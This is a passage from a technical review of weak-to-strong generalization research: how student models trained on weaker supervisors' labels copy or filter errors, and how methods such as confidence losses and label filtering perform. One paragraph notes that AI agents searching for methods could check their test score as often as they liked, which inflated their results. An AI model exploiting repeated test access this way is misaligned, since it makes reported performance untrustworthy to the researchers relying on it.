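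The researchers paired each of four supervisors, with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of three students, with 7 to 9 billion. They ran weak-to-strong training on all 12 pairs for each of 15 language datasets, for 180 runs. For each dataset, they randomly split 10,000 training examples in half, using one half to train the supervisor and having the supervisor label the other. Unlike in naive finetuning, the training loss also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, which probably made it follow the supervisor less closely.

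The researchers first asked whether students gain more from supervisors that are unlike them. They measured similarity as agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the models' predicted probabilities instead of only their final answers.

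Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. This is partly expected, because a student that starts out much less accurate than its supervisor has more to gain and also tends to give different answers. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Similarity also depended mostly on the task and hardly at all on the pair of models, so the 180 runs provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

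Another weakness of the correlation as evidence of transferred knowledge is that it uses the student's similarity to the supervisor before weak-to-strong training, when the student may not yet have been using everything it knew. A low similarity could then mean that the student had a lot of latent knowledge for the labels to bring out, which is what the elicitation reading predicts. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't capture latent knowledge, so they ran a second test.

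For this they also trained a strong ceiling model for each student, sorted the questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered them correctly, and measured the weak-to-strong student's accuracy in each group. The table gives average accuracies for new test questions and for the questions whose weak labels the student had trained on.

| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Student's accuracy on new questions | Student's accuracy on its training questions |
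|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% | 98% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% | 59% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 9% |

The 42.2% is the student's accuracy on new questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Each question has only two possible answers, so the student agreed with the supervisor on 42.2% of these questions and with the ceiling model on the other 57.8%. This accuracy is not the share of the student's improvement that came from the supervisor's knowledge.

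Goel and colleagues reason that the ceiling model shows what the student can do with its own knowledge, so correct answers in this group must come from the supervisor. They attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, because the supervisor was wrong in those cases. They conclude that both contribute, and that current training makes better use of elicitation.

The two groups of questions differ greatly in size, which the accuracy percentages don't show. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The supervisor, the ceiling model or both were right on 89.2% of questions, so only the supervisor was right on about 3%, and only the ceiling model on about 10%. If we multiply these shares by the student's accuracy in each group, the first group contributes a little over one percentage point to the student's total score and the second about seven. This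 estimate is rough because it combines averages over very different tasks, but even on the paper's own interpretation, the supervisor's extra knowledge contributes little to the student's score.

These figures also leave out three other weak models that Goel and colleagues tried as supervisors. They removed these models from the analysis because training on their labels made the student less accurate on some tasks.

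### Is the ceiling really a ceiling?

The argument for transfer depends on the ceiling model showing everything the student could do by itself. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling similarly, as intuitively corresponding to "everything the strong model knows". But a ceiling model comes from one finetuning run on one set of correct labels, and a different run might bring out different knowledge. If so, a student can correctly answer a question that its ceiling model gets wrong without having learned anything from the supervisor.

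Some evidence suggests that ceilings can be raised. In their reward-modelling tests, Burns and colleagues first trained the large model to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. This made both the student and the ceiling model more accurate, so the ordinary ceiling had probably underestimated what the large model could do. But the extra training may also have added knowledge, since some of the responses came from humans or stronger models.

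The results of Goel and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they finetuned models on correct labels from the other half of the training data, about 10–11% of the predictions changed. They use this to argue that the student was right mostly by chance on 12% of the questions that both other models got wrong. The same kind of change may also explain much of the 42.2%.

Suppose a ceiling model and its retrained version are equally accurate. Each changed answer to a yes-or-no question either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so about half the changes, or 5% of all questions, must be corrections. The original model was wrong on 13.7% of questions, so retraining it on different correct labels, with no supervisor involved, would fix more than a third of its mistakes.

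Retraining would probably change the answers to borderline questions most often. Questions the supervisor got right are more likely to be borderline than questions both models got wrong, so 12% is probably too low a baseline for the 42.2%. A fairer baseline would be a second ceiling model's accuracy on the same questions. The calculation above is also a rough one based on averages, and it can't show how much transfer would be left.

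The student's accuracy on questions that only the supervisor got right was similar within and across model families, averaging 41.3% for the three pairs from the same family and 42.5% for the other nine. It depended more on the student, at around 47% for Gemma-2-9B and 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Any transfer might also be greater between models from different developers, because they learned from different text, so the similar averages are evidence against transfer. That evidence is weak, since the percentages don't show how many such questions each pair had.

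Comparing the table's two columns gives better evidence that students learn particular answers from labels. Neither the supervisor nor the ceiling model had trained on either set of questions, but the student had trained on weak labels for one of them. Where only the supervisor was right, having the label raised the student's accuracy from 42.2% to 59%. Where only the supervisor was wrong, having the label lowered it from 71.9% to 56%. These changes, about 17 and 16 points, are almost the same size, as one would expect if the student learns from right and wrong labels alike. An imperfect ceiling doesn't explain the differences between the columns, because the same kind of ceiling model defines the groups in both. The student does learn answers to the questions it sees with weak labels, but much less of this carries over to new questions.

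### What the student inherits

Theoretical work also gives reasons why weak labels might do more than name a task. In one simple model from *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), the student learns easy features of the task from its teacher and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture, so label learning and elicitation work together. In another, the student does better than its teacher without hidden knowledge in either, because it has a more suitable amount of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

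Li and Cai give a small example of how wrong labels can beat correct ones. Suppose the true value is 1, and the student's training method always halves the number it is given. The student outputs 0.5 if it is trained on the correct label, 1, but outputs the true value if it is trained on a wrong label, 2. The wrong label adds no information that the student lacked, but its error happens to cancel the student's own. Therefore, even in theory, training on correct labels does not always set an upper limit on the student's performance.

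Most of their paper concerns which of the supervisor's errors reach the student. In their simplest model, described earlier, the student does better than its supervisor only if the error it filters out is greater than *A*, the error it would have even with perfect labels:

$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{student's error} = \lVert Qe \rVert^2 - A$$

*Qe* is the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can't express. A student may therefore outperform one supervisor but not another that is equally accurate.

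Whether an error is easy to learn depends on the student as well as on the error. A rule such as "wrong on the longest questions" is short in English, but a student will learn it only if the student's features represent length. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when their errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

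All their experiments are synthetic, and they leave it open whether accuracy and value come apart this much in practice.

They also prove that labels alone can't determine which parts the student should keep. They construct two situations with the same questions, the same two supervisors and the same students, but different true answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. Without any correct answers, no method can distinguish the two situations, however many weak labels it has. This limit applies to language models too, because the same weak labels are compatible with different sets of correct answers.

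## What does the student learn when weak labels are wrong?

Training rewards a student for matching every weak label, right or wrong, but the student may not learn the mistakes. Researchers measure how many it has learned by comparing its answers with the supervisor's on new test questions. They can also add known types of errors to the labels and see which ones the student repeats.

### Counting repeated errors

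Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is *w* and the agreement is *A*. Even if the student agrees with every correct answer the supervisor gives, that accounts for only *w* of the agreement. The rest, *A* − *w*, must come from questions the supervisor gets wrong, which make up 1 − *w* of the test. This gives a lower limit:

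$$\text{share of supervisor's errors repeated} \geq \frac{A - w}{1 - w}$$

If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 83%, the student repeats at least 43% of the supervisor's errors (13 of every 30).

Such a student can still be much better than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and 300 wrong. The student might agree with it on 665 of the 700 and 165 of the 300, or 830 questions in total. On the other 135 questions that the supervisor got wrong, the student gives the opposite answer, which is correct. The student therefore gets 665 + 135 = 800 questions right, an accuracy of 80%. If the strong ceiling were 90%, its PGR would be 50%, even though it repeats 55% of its supervisor's errors.

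A student whose errors were independent of the supervisor's would agree with it much less often. If that student were 90% accurate, both models would be right on 63% of questions and both wrong on 3%, so they would agree on 66%.

With naive finetuning, Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, in the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for models of all sizes. They conclude that the students were imitating some of the supervisor's errors. But agreement above the supervisor's accuracy shows only that students repeat some errors, and two models can miss the same question because it is hard or misleading. A ceiling model trained without weak labels would also repeat some of the supervisor's errors, so its agreement with the supervisor would be a useful baseline.

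### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Changes during training are better evidence of imitation because they compare a student with its own earlier state. Burns and colleagues measured students' accuracy against the correct labels throughout training. In reward modelling, accuracy typically rose throughout when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student had gone through the data once.

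The students were probably learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and applying them to new questions. Models usually overfit by memorising examples they have seen several times, but these students' accuracy fell before they had seen any example twice. Questions that are hard for both student and supervisor can't explain the fall, because the same student had been more accurate earlier in the run.

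The students on the language tasks trained for two epochs, or passes through the data, and also overfitted. Stopping each run at its most accurate point gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. In reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. This isn't a usable method, because finding the most accurate point requires the correct labels that weak-to-strong training is supposed to do without.

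This pattern suggests that both readings are partly right, at different times. A few hundred labels can be enough to identify a task, so the early improvement may come mostly from elicitation and the later decline mostly from learning the weak labels.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when students train for longer. The supervisors were two very small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Base, and the students were larger models from the same families. The task was to judge which of two responses people would prefer for its harmlessness. With more epochs, the students' predictions moved closer to the supervisor's and their accuracy fell. GPT-2-XL's accuracy dropped below its supervisor's 90.95%. A perfect imitator would have matched the supervisor's accuracy, so GPT-2-XL must have added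 mistakes of its own, perhaps by memorising some of its 4,000 weak labels.

Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on what a student can gain:

$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{student's error} \leq C\sqrt{D}$$

*D* measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the supervisor's, and *C* is a constant. Naive finetuning trains the student to minimize *D*. If *D* reached zero, the student would gain nothing over the supervisor.

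Whether a student overtakes its supervisor can depend on the amount of data as well as the length of training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a simulation in which a small network learned from a weaker one. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fitted its labels perfectly but was about as accurate as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000, it overtook the supervisor. With 20,000, it overtook the supervisor early on and then got worse as training continued.

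*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations for why students don't absorb all their teachers' errors. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, it may have heavier or different regularisation, or its training may stop before it has absorbed everything. The falling accuracy supports the third explanation for large gaps. But early stopping can't be the only explanation, since larger students copy fewer errors than smaller ones even without it.

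### Labels with the same accuracy but different errors

Burns and colleagues suspected that the results depended on how easily a student could imitate its supervisor's errors, so they built artificial supervisors to test this. They first used science questions, represented by a mid-sized model's internal features. The student and supervisors were all linear classifiers, but the student used all the features and each supervisor used only some of them. The student could therefore imitate a supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions. Students trained on these labels were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct.

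The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until their error rate matched that of the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these were far more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

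The reason is that a student learns from many labels at once. Group together questions that look similar to the student and have the same correct answer, and let *r* be the share of correct labels in a group. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels as well as it can will give each group its more common label. On yes-or-no questions, this means that

$$\text{label accuracy} = \text{average of } r, \qquad \text{student accuracy} = \text{share of questions with } r > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

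If 30% of labels are flipped at random, *r* is 0.7 in every group and the student gets everything right. In the earlier example, the labels are also 70% accurate, but the supervisor is wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions. If the student can recognise a long question, *r* is 1 for the shorter questions and 0 for the longest, and the student is right on 70%. Real students have limited data and don't fit every pattern, so their results are less extreme.

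Burns and colleagues then made multiple sets of labels for each of several language datasets, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident. In a deliberately hostile version, they flipped labels where the ceiling model was most confidently correct. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With errors on the longest questions, students started copying the errors much sooner than they did with a real weak model's labels. Results with real weak models fell in between, and students often improved for a while before overfitting.

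In the most extreme test, the researchers made imitation trivial. They added the supervisor's opinion on whether the answer was correct to every prompt, then asked what the student thought. The average PGR was 0.2%, compared with about 20% for the same tasks without this addition.

The added sentence did not remove any of the student's knowledge of science or ethics, but it gave the student a second way to match the labels. The student could already judge whether an answer was correct and repeat an opinion from the prompt, but only repeating the opinion matched every label, including the wrong ones. So even if finetuning only brings out existing abilities, it may bring out the wrong one. Ordinary supervisors don't write their answers next to the question, but Burns and colleagues worry that future models will have read so much human writing that they can predict a human reviewer's judgement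 almost as easily as if it were in the prompt.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) reports a similar comparison for medical images, with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, as the supervisor. On two benchmarks, students trained on its labels scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower in AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than students trained on equally inaccurate labels with random errors. On a third benchmark, of chest X-rays with 15 classes, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones. With many classes, a model's mistakes may carry some information that random errors don't, for instance if it confuses conditions that look alike.

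### When a student can correct its teacher

A weak supervisor normally makes the same mistake every time it sees the same question, so random flips are not a realistic model of its errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) examines how a student can correct these repeated errors.

The main example is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by counting the same two words, and it will copy every error, but one that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning may do better.

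The theory requires that enough of the wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. For example, the rule would label "an incredible waste of time" as positive and "a horrible waste of time" as negative. A student that treats the two phrases alike can't match both labels. If it copies the error on the first, it must also get the second wrong.

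For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the bound on its error in each class is

$$\text{student's error} \leq D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here *α* is the share of labels that are wrong, *D* is the share of labels the student disagrees with, and *c* measures how well neighbours connect the correctly and wrongly labelled examples. If *c* is zero, the bound is *α* + *D*. The student is guaranteed to be more accurate than its labels if *D* is less than 3*cα*/2.

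Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, using a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. For negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and *c* was about 0.85. The student disagreed with 12% of the labels, which is below the threshold of 14%, so it should improve on the rule. It did, and was wrong on only 4% of these reviews. For positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and *c* was only about 0.50. The student disagreed with 29% of the labels, above the threshold of 25%, and was wrong on 35% of the reviews, slightly more than the rule.

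The student also classified reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, where it had no answers to copy. It was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, while guessing would be wrong on about half. It had learned from two words that the task was to judge sentiment, and it relied on its pretrained representation to do so. This is good evidence for elicitation, even though the same student reproduced many of the rule's errors elsewhere.

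The experiment used one dataset and a frozen representation. Finetuning a whole language model on the labels changes its representation, so examples that start as neighbours may not stay neighbours.

### Rewarding the student's own opinion

If naive finetuning teaches a student too many errors, an obvious response is to give its own opinion more weight. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss:

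$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

*f(x)* is the probability that the student assigns to "yes" for question *x*, and *f_w(x)* is the supervisor's probability. The term with a hat is the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 if *f(x)* is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. *α* is the weight on the student's own answer. It rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

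This is the same as training on a blend of the weak label and the student's firm answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. With *α* at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This loss therefore makes the student more confident in "yes", whereas naive finetuning would have pulled it towards "no".

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer errors. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than the weak labels it had trained on. For smaller students, however, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning.

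The loss provides almost no information about the correct answers, so most of the improvement probably came from knowledge already in the student. This supports the idea that the knowledge is there to elicit, but it also means that naive finetuning had elicited little of it.

The loss supplies only the balance between the classes. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which made sense because they had balanced their datasets. If only 10% of the correct answers were "yes", the same threshold would assign wrong firm answers to at least 40% of the batch. They suggest estimating the balance from the weak model's predictions in such cases. The balancing step made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but helped significantly for a few. They also got poor results from related confidence losses when the data was highly unbalanced.

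Burns and colleagues tried to make the weak labels harder to imitate by using stronger regularisation, a loss designed for noisy labels, and random noise added to the labels, but this did not work. With the added noise, students imitated the supervisor less well but were no more accurate. In these preliminary tests, students needed something better to learn as well as some resistance to the errors.

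### Avoiding the wrong labels

More recent methods estimate which labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains the strong student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows PGR for Qwen-14B, a student with 14 billion parameters, on three yes-or-no datasets.

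| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Naive finetuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | Selective method | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Naive finetuning | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | All weak labels plus self-assessment training | 64.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
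| Qwen-1.8B | Selective method | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

The selective method did best in every column for both supervisors. On BoolQ, which has questions about short passages, the confidence loss made the student worse than GPT-2, its supervisor. Rewarding confidence also reinforces a student's mistakes, so it can do harm when the student's early predictions are poor.

Some of the improvement comes from extra training rather than from avoiding wrong labels. To learn when it knows an answer, the model needs correct labels from another dataset, in this case the science questions in ARC. A control with this extra training but no selection of labels (the second-to-last row of the table) achieved about three quarters of the selective method's improvement over naive finetuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. Learning whether its answers are correct is very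 close to the test task, so the extra training may have taught the student what the task was. The self-assessment also has limits, since after training on ARC it did no better than chance at predicting which grade-school maths problems the model could solve.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look for signs of error in the supervisor instead. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is correct, then keep only the most trusted labels. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, 98% of the multiple-choice labels they kept were correct, although the supervisor averaged only 52.6% on the tests.

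The filter made the biggest difference with OLMo2-13B, a student that scored 73.8% before finetuning. It scored 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% on filtered ones and 81.2% on correct ones. Its supervisor scored 43.1%, so the ordinary PGR for random weak labels would be about 83%, even though those labels improved the student by less than one point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's starting score, which gives 12% for the random labels and 96% for the filtered ones.

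Wrong labels do not always do this much harm. Qwen3-14B rose from 79.4% to 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and to 87.0% with correct ones, so a supervisor that was wrong nearly half the time still produced most of the possible gain. Filtering changes the number of errors, but it also tends to keep easier questions, because the most trusted labels tend to belong to them. The small network also needs correct labels from a related dataset, and it becomes less reliable when the task format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

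The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment found several methods based on similar ideas. One estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each question and combines this with the strong model's own opinion to correct the label. It reached a PGR of 78% on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents' best method reached 97%, compared with 23% for the best of four earlier methods that the researchers had tuned by hand. However, the agents could check their test score as often as they liked, which gave them some indirect information about the correct answers. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on a production model, the improvement was only half a point, which was within the noise.

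Besides the weak labels, each of these methods uses the class balance, correct labels for another dataset or repeated test scores. This is consistent with Li and Cai's proof that weak labels alone can't determine which of their parts to keep. Little extra information may be enough. For linear students, Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to decide how far to trust each supervisor does not grow with the size of the student's representation. It depends on the number of unresolved differences between the supervisors, which is always smaller than the number of supervisors.

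### Wrong labels and wrong demonstrations

Models often learn a lot from demonstrations with wrong answers. In an experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, a model kept two thirds of its gain when every reasoning trace in its demonstrations ended in a wrong answer. In weak-to-strong training, however, wrong labels can eliminate the benefit.

One explanation is that a wrong answer makes up a smaller share of a reasoning trace than of a one-word label. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the wrong final answer may be only a few of them. Training rewards the student for reproducing all the tokens, so nearly everything it learns is about how to set out a problem, check a step and finish with an answer. On a new question, it can keep this form and supply its own content. With a one-word label, the error is the whole target. If the supervisor writes "no" where the right label is "yes", the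 only correct thing the student can learn from that example is that "no" is a permitted answer.

This explanation can't be complete, because students trained on randomly flipped labels became far more accurate than the labels, even though each flipped label is entirely wrong. If the share of the target that is wrong were all that mattered, random errors would do as much harm as systematic ones. The correct pattern survived in the dataset as a whole because most labels for any given kind of question were still right. The student learns nothing useful from a wrongly labeled example, but other examples can make up for it if they don't contain the same error.

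The same principle helps explain why scattered errors in demonstrations did less harm than regular ones. The share of the target that is wrong can't explain why, in Misra and colleagues' experiments, the most damaging solutions were those in which only the final answer was wrong. Students can also overfit to solutions written by a weak model, so a longer target does not reliably protect them.

A student that sees only a few examples has less chance to average out label errors. When Burns and colleagues put five labelled examples in the prompt instead of finetuning, weak labels gave lower accuracy than correct ones. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time mislabels one or two of the five on average, and the remaining examples may not be enough for the student to tell which ones are wrong.

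How much of the target is wrong and how regular the errors are together suggest what a student should learn in the pirate example of Somerstep and colleagues. Every demonstration from Falcon 7B has the pirate voice, but only one names John Wayne as the star of *The Left Handed Gun*. A student should pick up the voice easily and learn little from a single mistake about a film. But if Falcon named the most famous cowboy actor whenever it was unsure, that pattern would appear in many demonstrations, and the student could learn it the same way it learns the voice.

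## Does it matter that the main tests are classification and reward modelling?

LIMA wrote whole answers, so its training could change their layout, tone and length as well as what they asserted. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, most students gave a yes-or-no judgement or a numerical score, and only the chess students produced text, one move at a time. There was hardly any format to learn, so these experiments can't show whether weak labels teach one. Their results also vary too much between tasks for a single PGR to represent them all.

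### What the students had to produce

For the 22 language datasets, Burns and colleagues replaced the layer that a language model uses to choose its next token with one that has only two outputs. They initialized the new layer with the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1". A student with this layer can't produce a rambling answer, a refusal or another question. The researchers also balanced the classes, so always answering "yes" would score about 50%.

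Kung and Peng's models may have gained most of their accuracy by learning which labels were permitted. That can't happen here, because the new layer fixes the permitted answers before training starts. The labels mainly show which judgement the researchers want, for example whether "1" means that a science answer is correct or that an excuse is valid. One or two sentences are enough to explain this, and Burns and colleagues explained it that way when they prompted models instead of finetuning them.

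Learning only the format couldn't produce a positive PGR. PGR measures the student's gain over the weak supervisor, which already knows the format because it trained on the same kind of output. A student that learned only the format would have to guess the answers.

In chess, the student reads the moves of a game so far and writes the next one. The models' pretraining data included games in the same notation, so this format was familiar too. Finetuning changes the aim slightly, from predicting the moves people played to finding the best move in a puzzle. The weak label is the move the supervisor rated most likely, without the probability it assigned.

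In reward modelling, a new layer with one output gives each response a score. The student reads the conversation once with each response, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that people prefer the second:

$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \sigma(s_2 - s_1)$$

*s₁* and *s₂* are the two scores, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.73 when *s₁* is higher by 1. Burns and colleagues initialized this layer with the weights for an arbitrary token, so at first the score had no particular connection with quality.

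| Task | Student's output | Weak label | PGR with naive finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Yes or no | Supervisor's probabilities | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | One written move | Supervisor's most likely move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modelling | A score for each response | Supervisor's probability that people prefer one response | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

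Language classification and reward modelling both come down to a choice between two options, and both use the supervisor's probabilities as labels. Yet they are at opposite ends of the table, so the kind of output doesn't explain these differences. Training differed in some ways, such as two passes through the data for the language tasks and one for reward modelling, but the most obvious difference is what the student has to judge.

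The output layer can still affect how well a reward model's training carries over to other data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that use a scoring layer with ones that write "A" or "B" as their verdict. The scoring models did better on new examples from the same dataset, while the models that write their verdict did better on a different benchmark. The comparison was preliminary and used ordinary preference labels, not weak ones. It also doesn't help explain the 10%, because Burns and colleagues tested their scoring models on the same kind of data they had trained them on, where a scoring layer should do well.

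The best method also differed by task. The confidence loss worked best for the language datasets, and bootstrapping worked best for chess. In bootstrapping, a supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a still larger one. This helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

### Chess students that got worse

Because the models already knew chess notation, Burns and colleagues could also test them on the puzzles with no finetuning. Some strong students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had before finetuning.

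This is hard to reconcile with a strict elicitation reading. If weak labels only pointed a student to a task it could already do, at worst they would have no effect. These students at first wrote legal notation and solved more puzzles, then lost some of that ability. The most likely cause is the content of the labels, many of which were bad moves.

Finetuning can bring out the wrong ability, as it did when students learned to repeat an opinion in the prompt. A defender of elicitation could therefore argue that the labels here brought out the ability to play like a weaker player. But the student had seen fairly little weak play, because the pretraining data included only games by players rated at least 1800, a strong amateur level. A small language model's mistakes also may not look much like a weak human's.

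Copying bad moves may not be the only cause. In another test, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct moves, but only for easy puzzles. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as with no finetuning, or slightly worse. So a model can lose a little skill on hard puzzles even when every label is right. A weak supervisor's correct labels are probably mostly for easy puzzles, which could have a similar effect.

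PGR doesn't account for the student's starting point, so it would have overstated the benefit of weak labels in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiment. It can even be positive when weak labels make the student worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 10% of puzzles, the ceiling model solves 60%, and the student solves 30% before finetuning and 25% after. The student's PGR is 30%. Comparing a student with its own starting point is easy in chess but harder in reward modelling, because a reward model's scoring layer gives meaningless scores until it has had some training.

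### Training on the responses before the preferences

Burns and colleagues thought that reward-modelling students might do better if the task were more salient, meaning that the pretrained model's internal representations made the relevant concept easier to use. A model may contain the information needed to tell a good response from a bad one, but in a form that is hard to extract with a short finetuning run. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on unlabelled online reviews came to represent sentiment clearly. Burns and colleagues tried the same approach with assistant responses.

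Each item in Burns and colleagues' data contained a conversation, at least two candidate responses and people's preferences between them. In generative finetuning, the extra step mentioned earlier, the student learns to predict the text of every response, without the preferences, before it trains on the weak labels. This step also made the ceiling model more accurate. Burns and colleagues measured PGR against the improved ceiling so that PGR wouldn't rise just because both models had improved.

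Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR also rose when the weak supervisors received the same finetuning. When Burns and colleagues added early stopping based on correct labels, PGR reached about 30–40%, close to the results for language tasks and chess, but well over half the gap remained.

The extra step is similar to instruction tuning because the student trains on full responses and learns how an assistant writes, which is mostly a matter of format. The main difference is that LIMA's demonstrations were all meant to be good, while this data included the responses that people had ranked worst. The student could learn the range of responses from this data, but information about which were better came only afterwards, from the weak labels.

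So one experiment contains both kinds of training, and they serve different purposes. A step with no information about preferences probably at least doubled a PGR of about 10%. It shouldn't have helped if the weak labels had been enough to direct the student to everything it knew about good responses. This is evidence that the student had relevant abilities that naive finetuning on weak labels failed to bring out.

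The evidence would be stronger if the responses had all come from weak writers. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, text from humans or stronger models may have leaked new content to the student. For example, a student that trains on a better programmer's answers may learn about programming and then judge code more accurately. The preferences shouldn't leak in this way, because the student saw the worst responses along with the best. Giving the supervisors the extra step doesn't rule out leakage, since a larger model may learn more from the same text. Burns and colleagues suggested repeating the test with responses from weaker models only, but left this for later work.

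Wang and colleagues use a similar sequence in GRAM. Their model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, without preference labels, and then learns to judge which of two responses is better. They argue that ordinary pretraining and finetuning don't teach a model enough about how responses relate to prompts. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, GRAM scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary scoring model and 5.1 points higher than an ordinary model that writes its verdict.

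Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, so any benefit from the first step can't have come from learning the basic format of an assistant's reply. But GRAM also uses label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain. They found this critical, so the 11.0 and 5.1 points don't measure the first step alone. Also, none of the labels came from a deliberately weak supervisor.

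### Why were the reward models so poor?

Burns and colleagues left this question open. Low salience is one possible explanation. Another is that preference labels contain house rules, meaning the annotators' particular tastes and their company's instructions. When a request is dangerous, one company's annotators might prefer a short refusal, and another's might prefer a long explanation. If nothing in the pretraining text identifies such a rule, the student can't recall it and has to learn it from the labels.

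Ordinary disagreement between annotators is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't work by itself. Suppose a random share *η* of the test labels is wrong. A model with true accuracy *a* then has a measured accuracy of

$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,a$$

Random disagreement changes the supervisor, student and ceiling scores in the same way. The *η* cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the factor 1 − 2*η* cancels in the division, so PGR stays the same. However, the gap becomes smaller and harder to measure.

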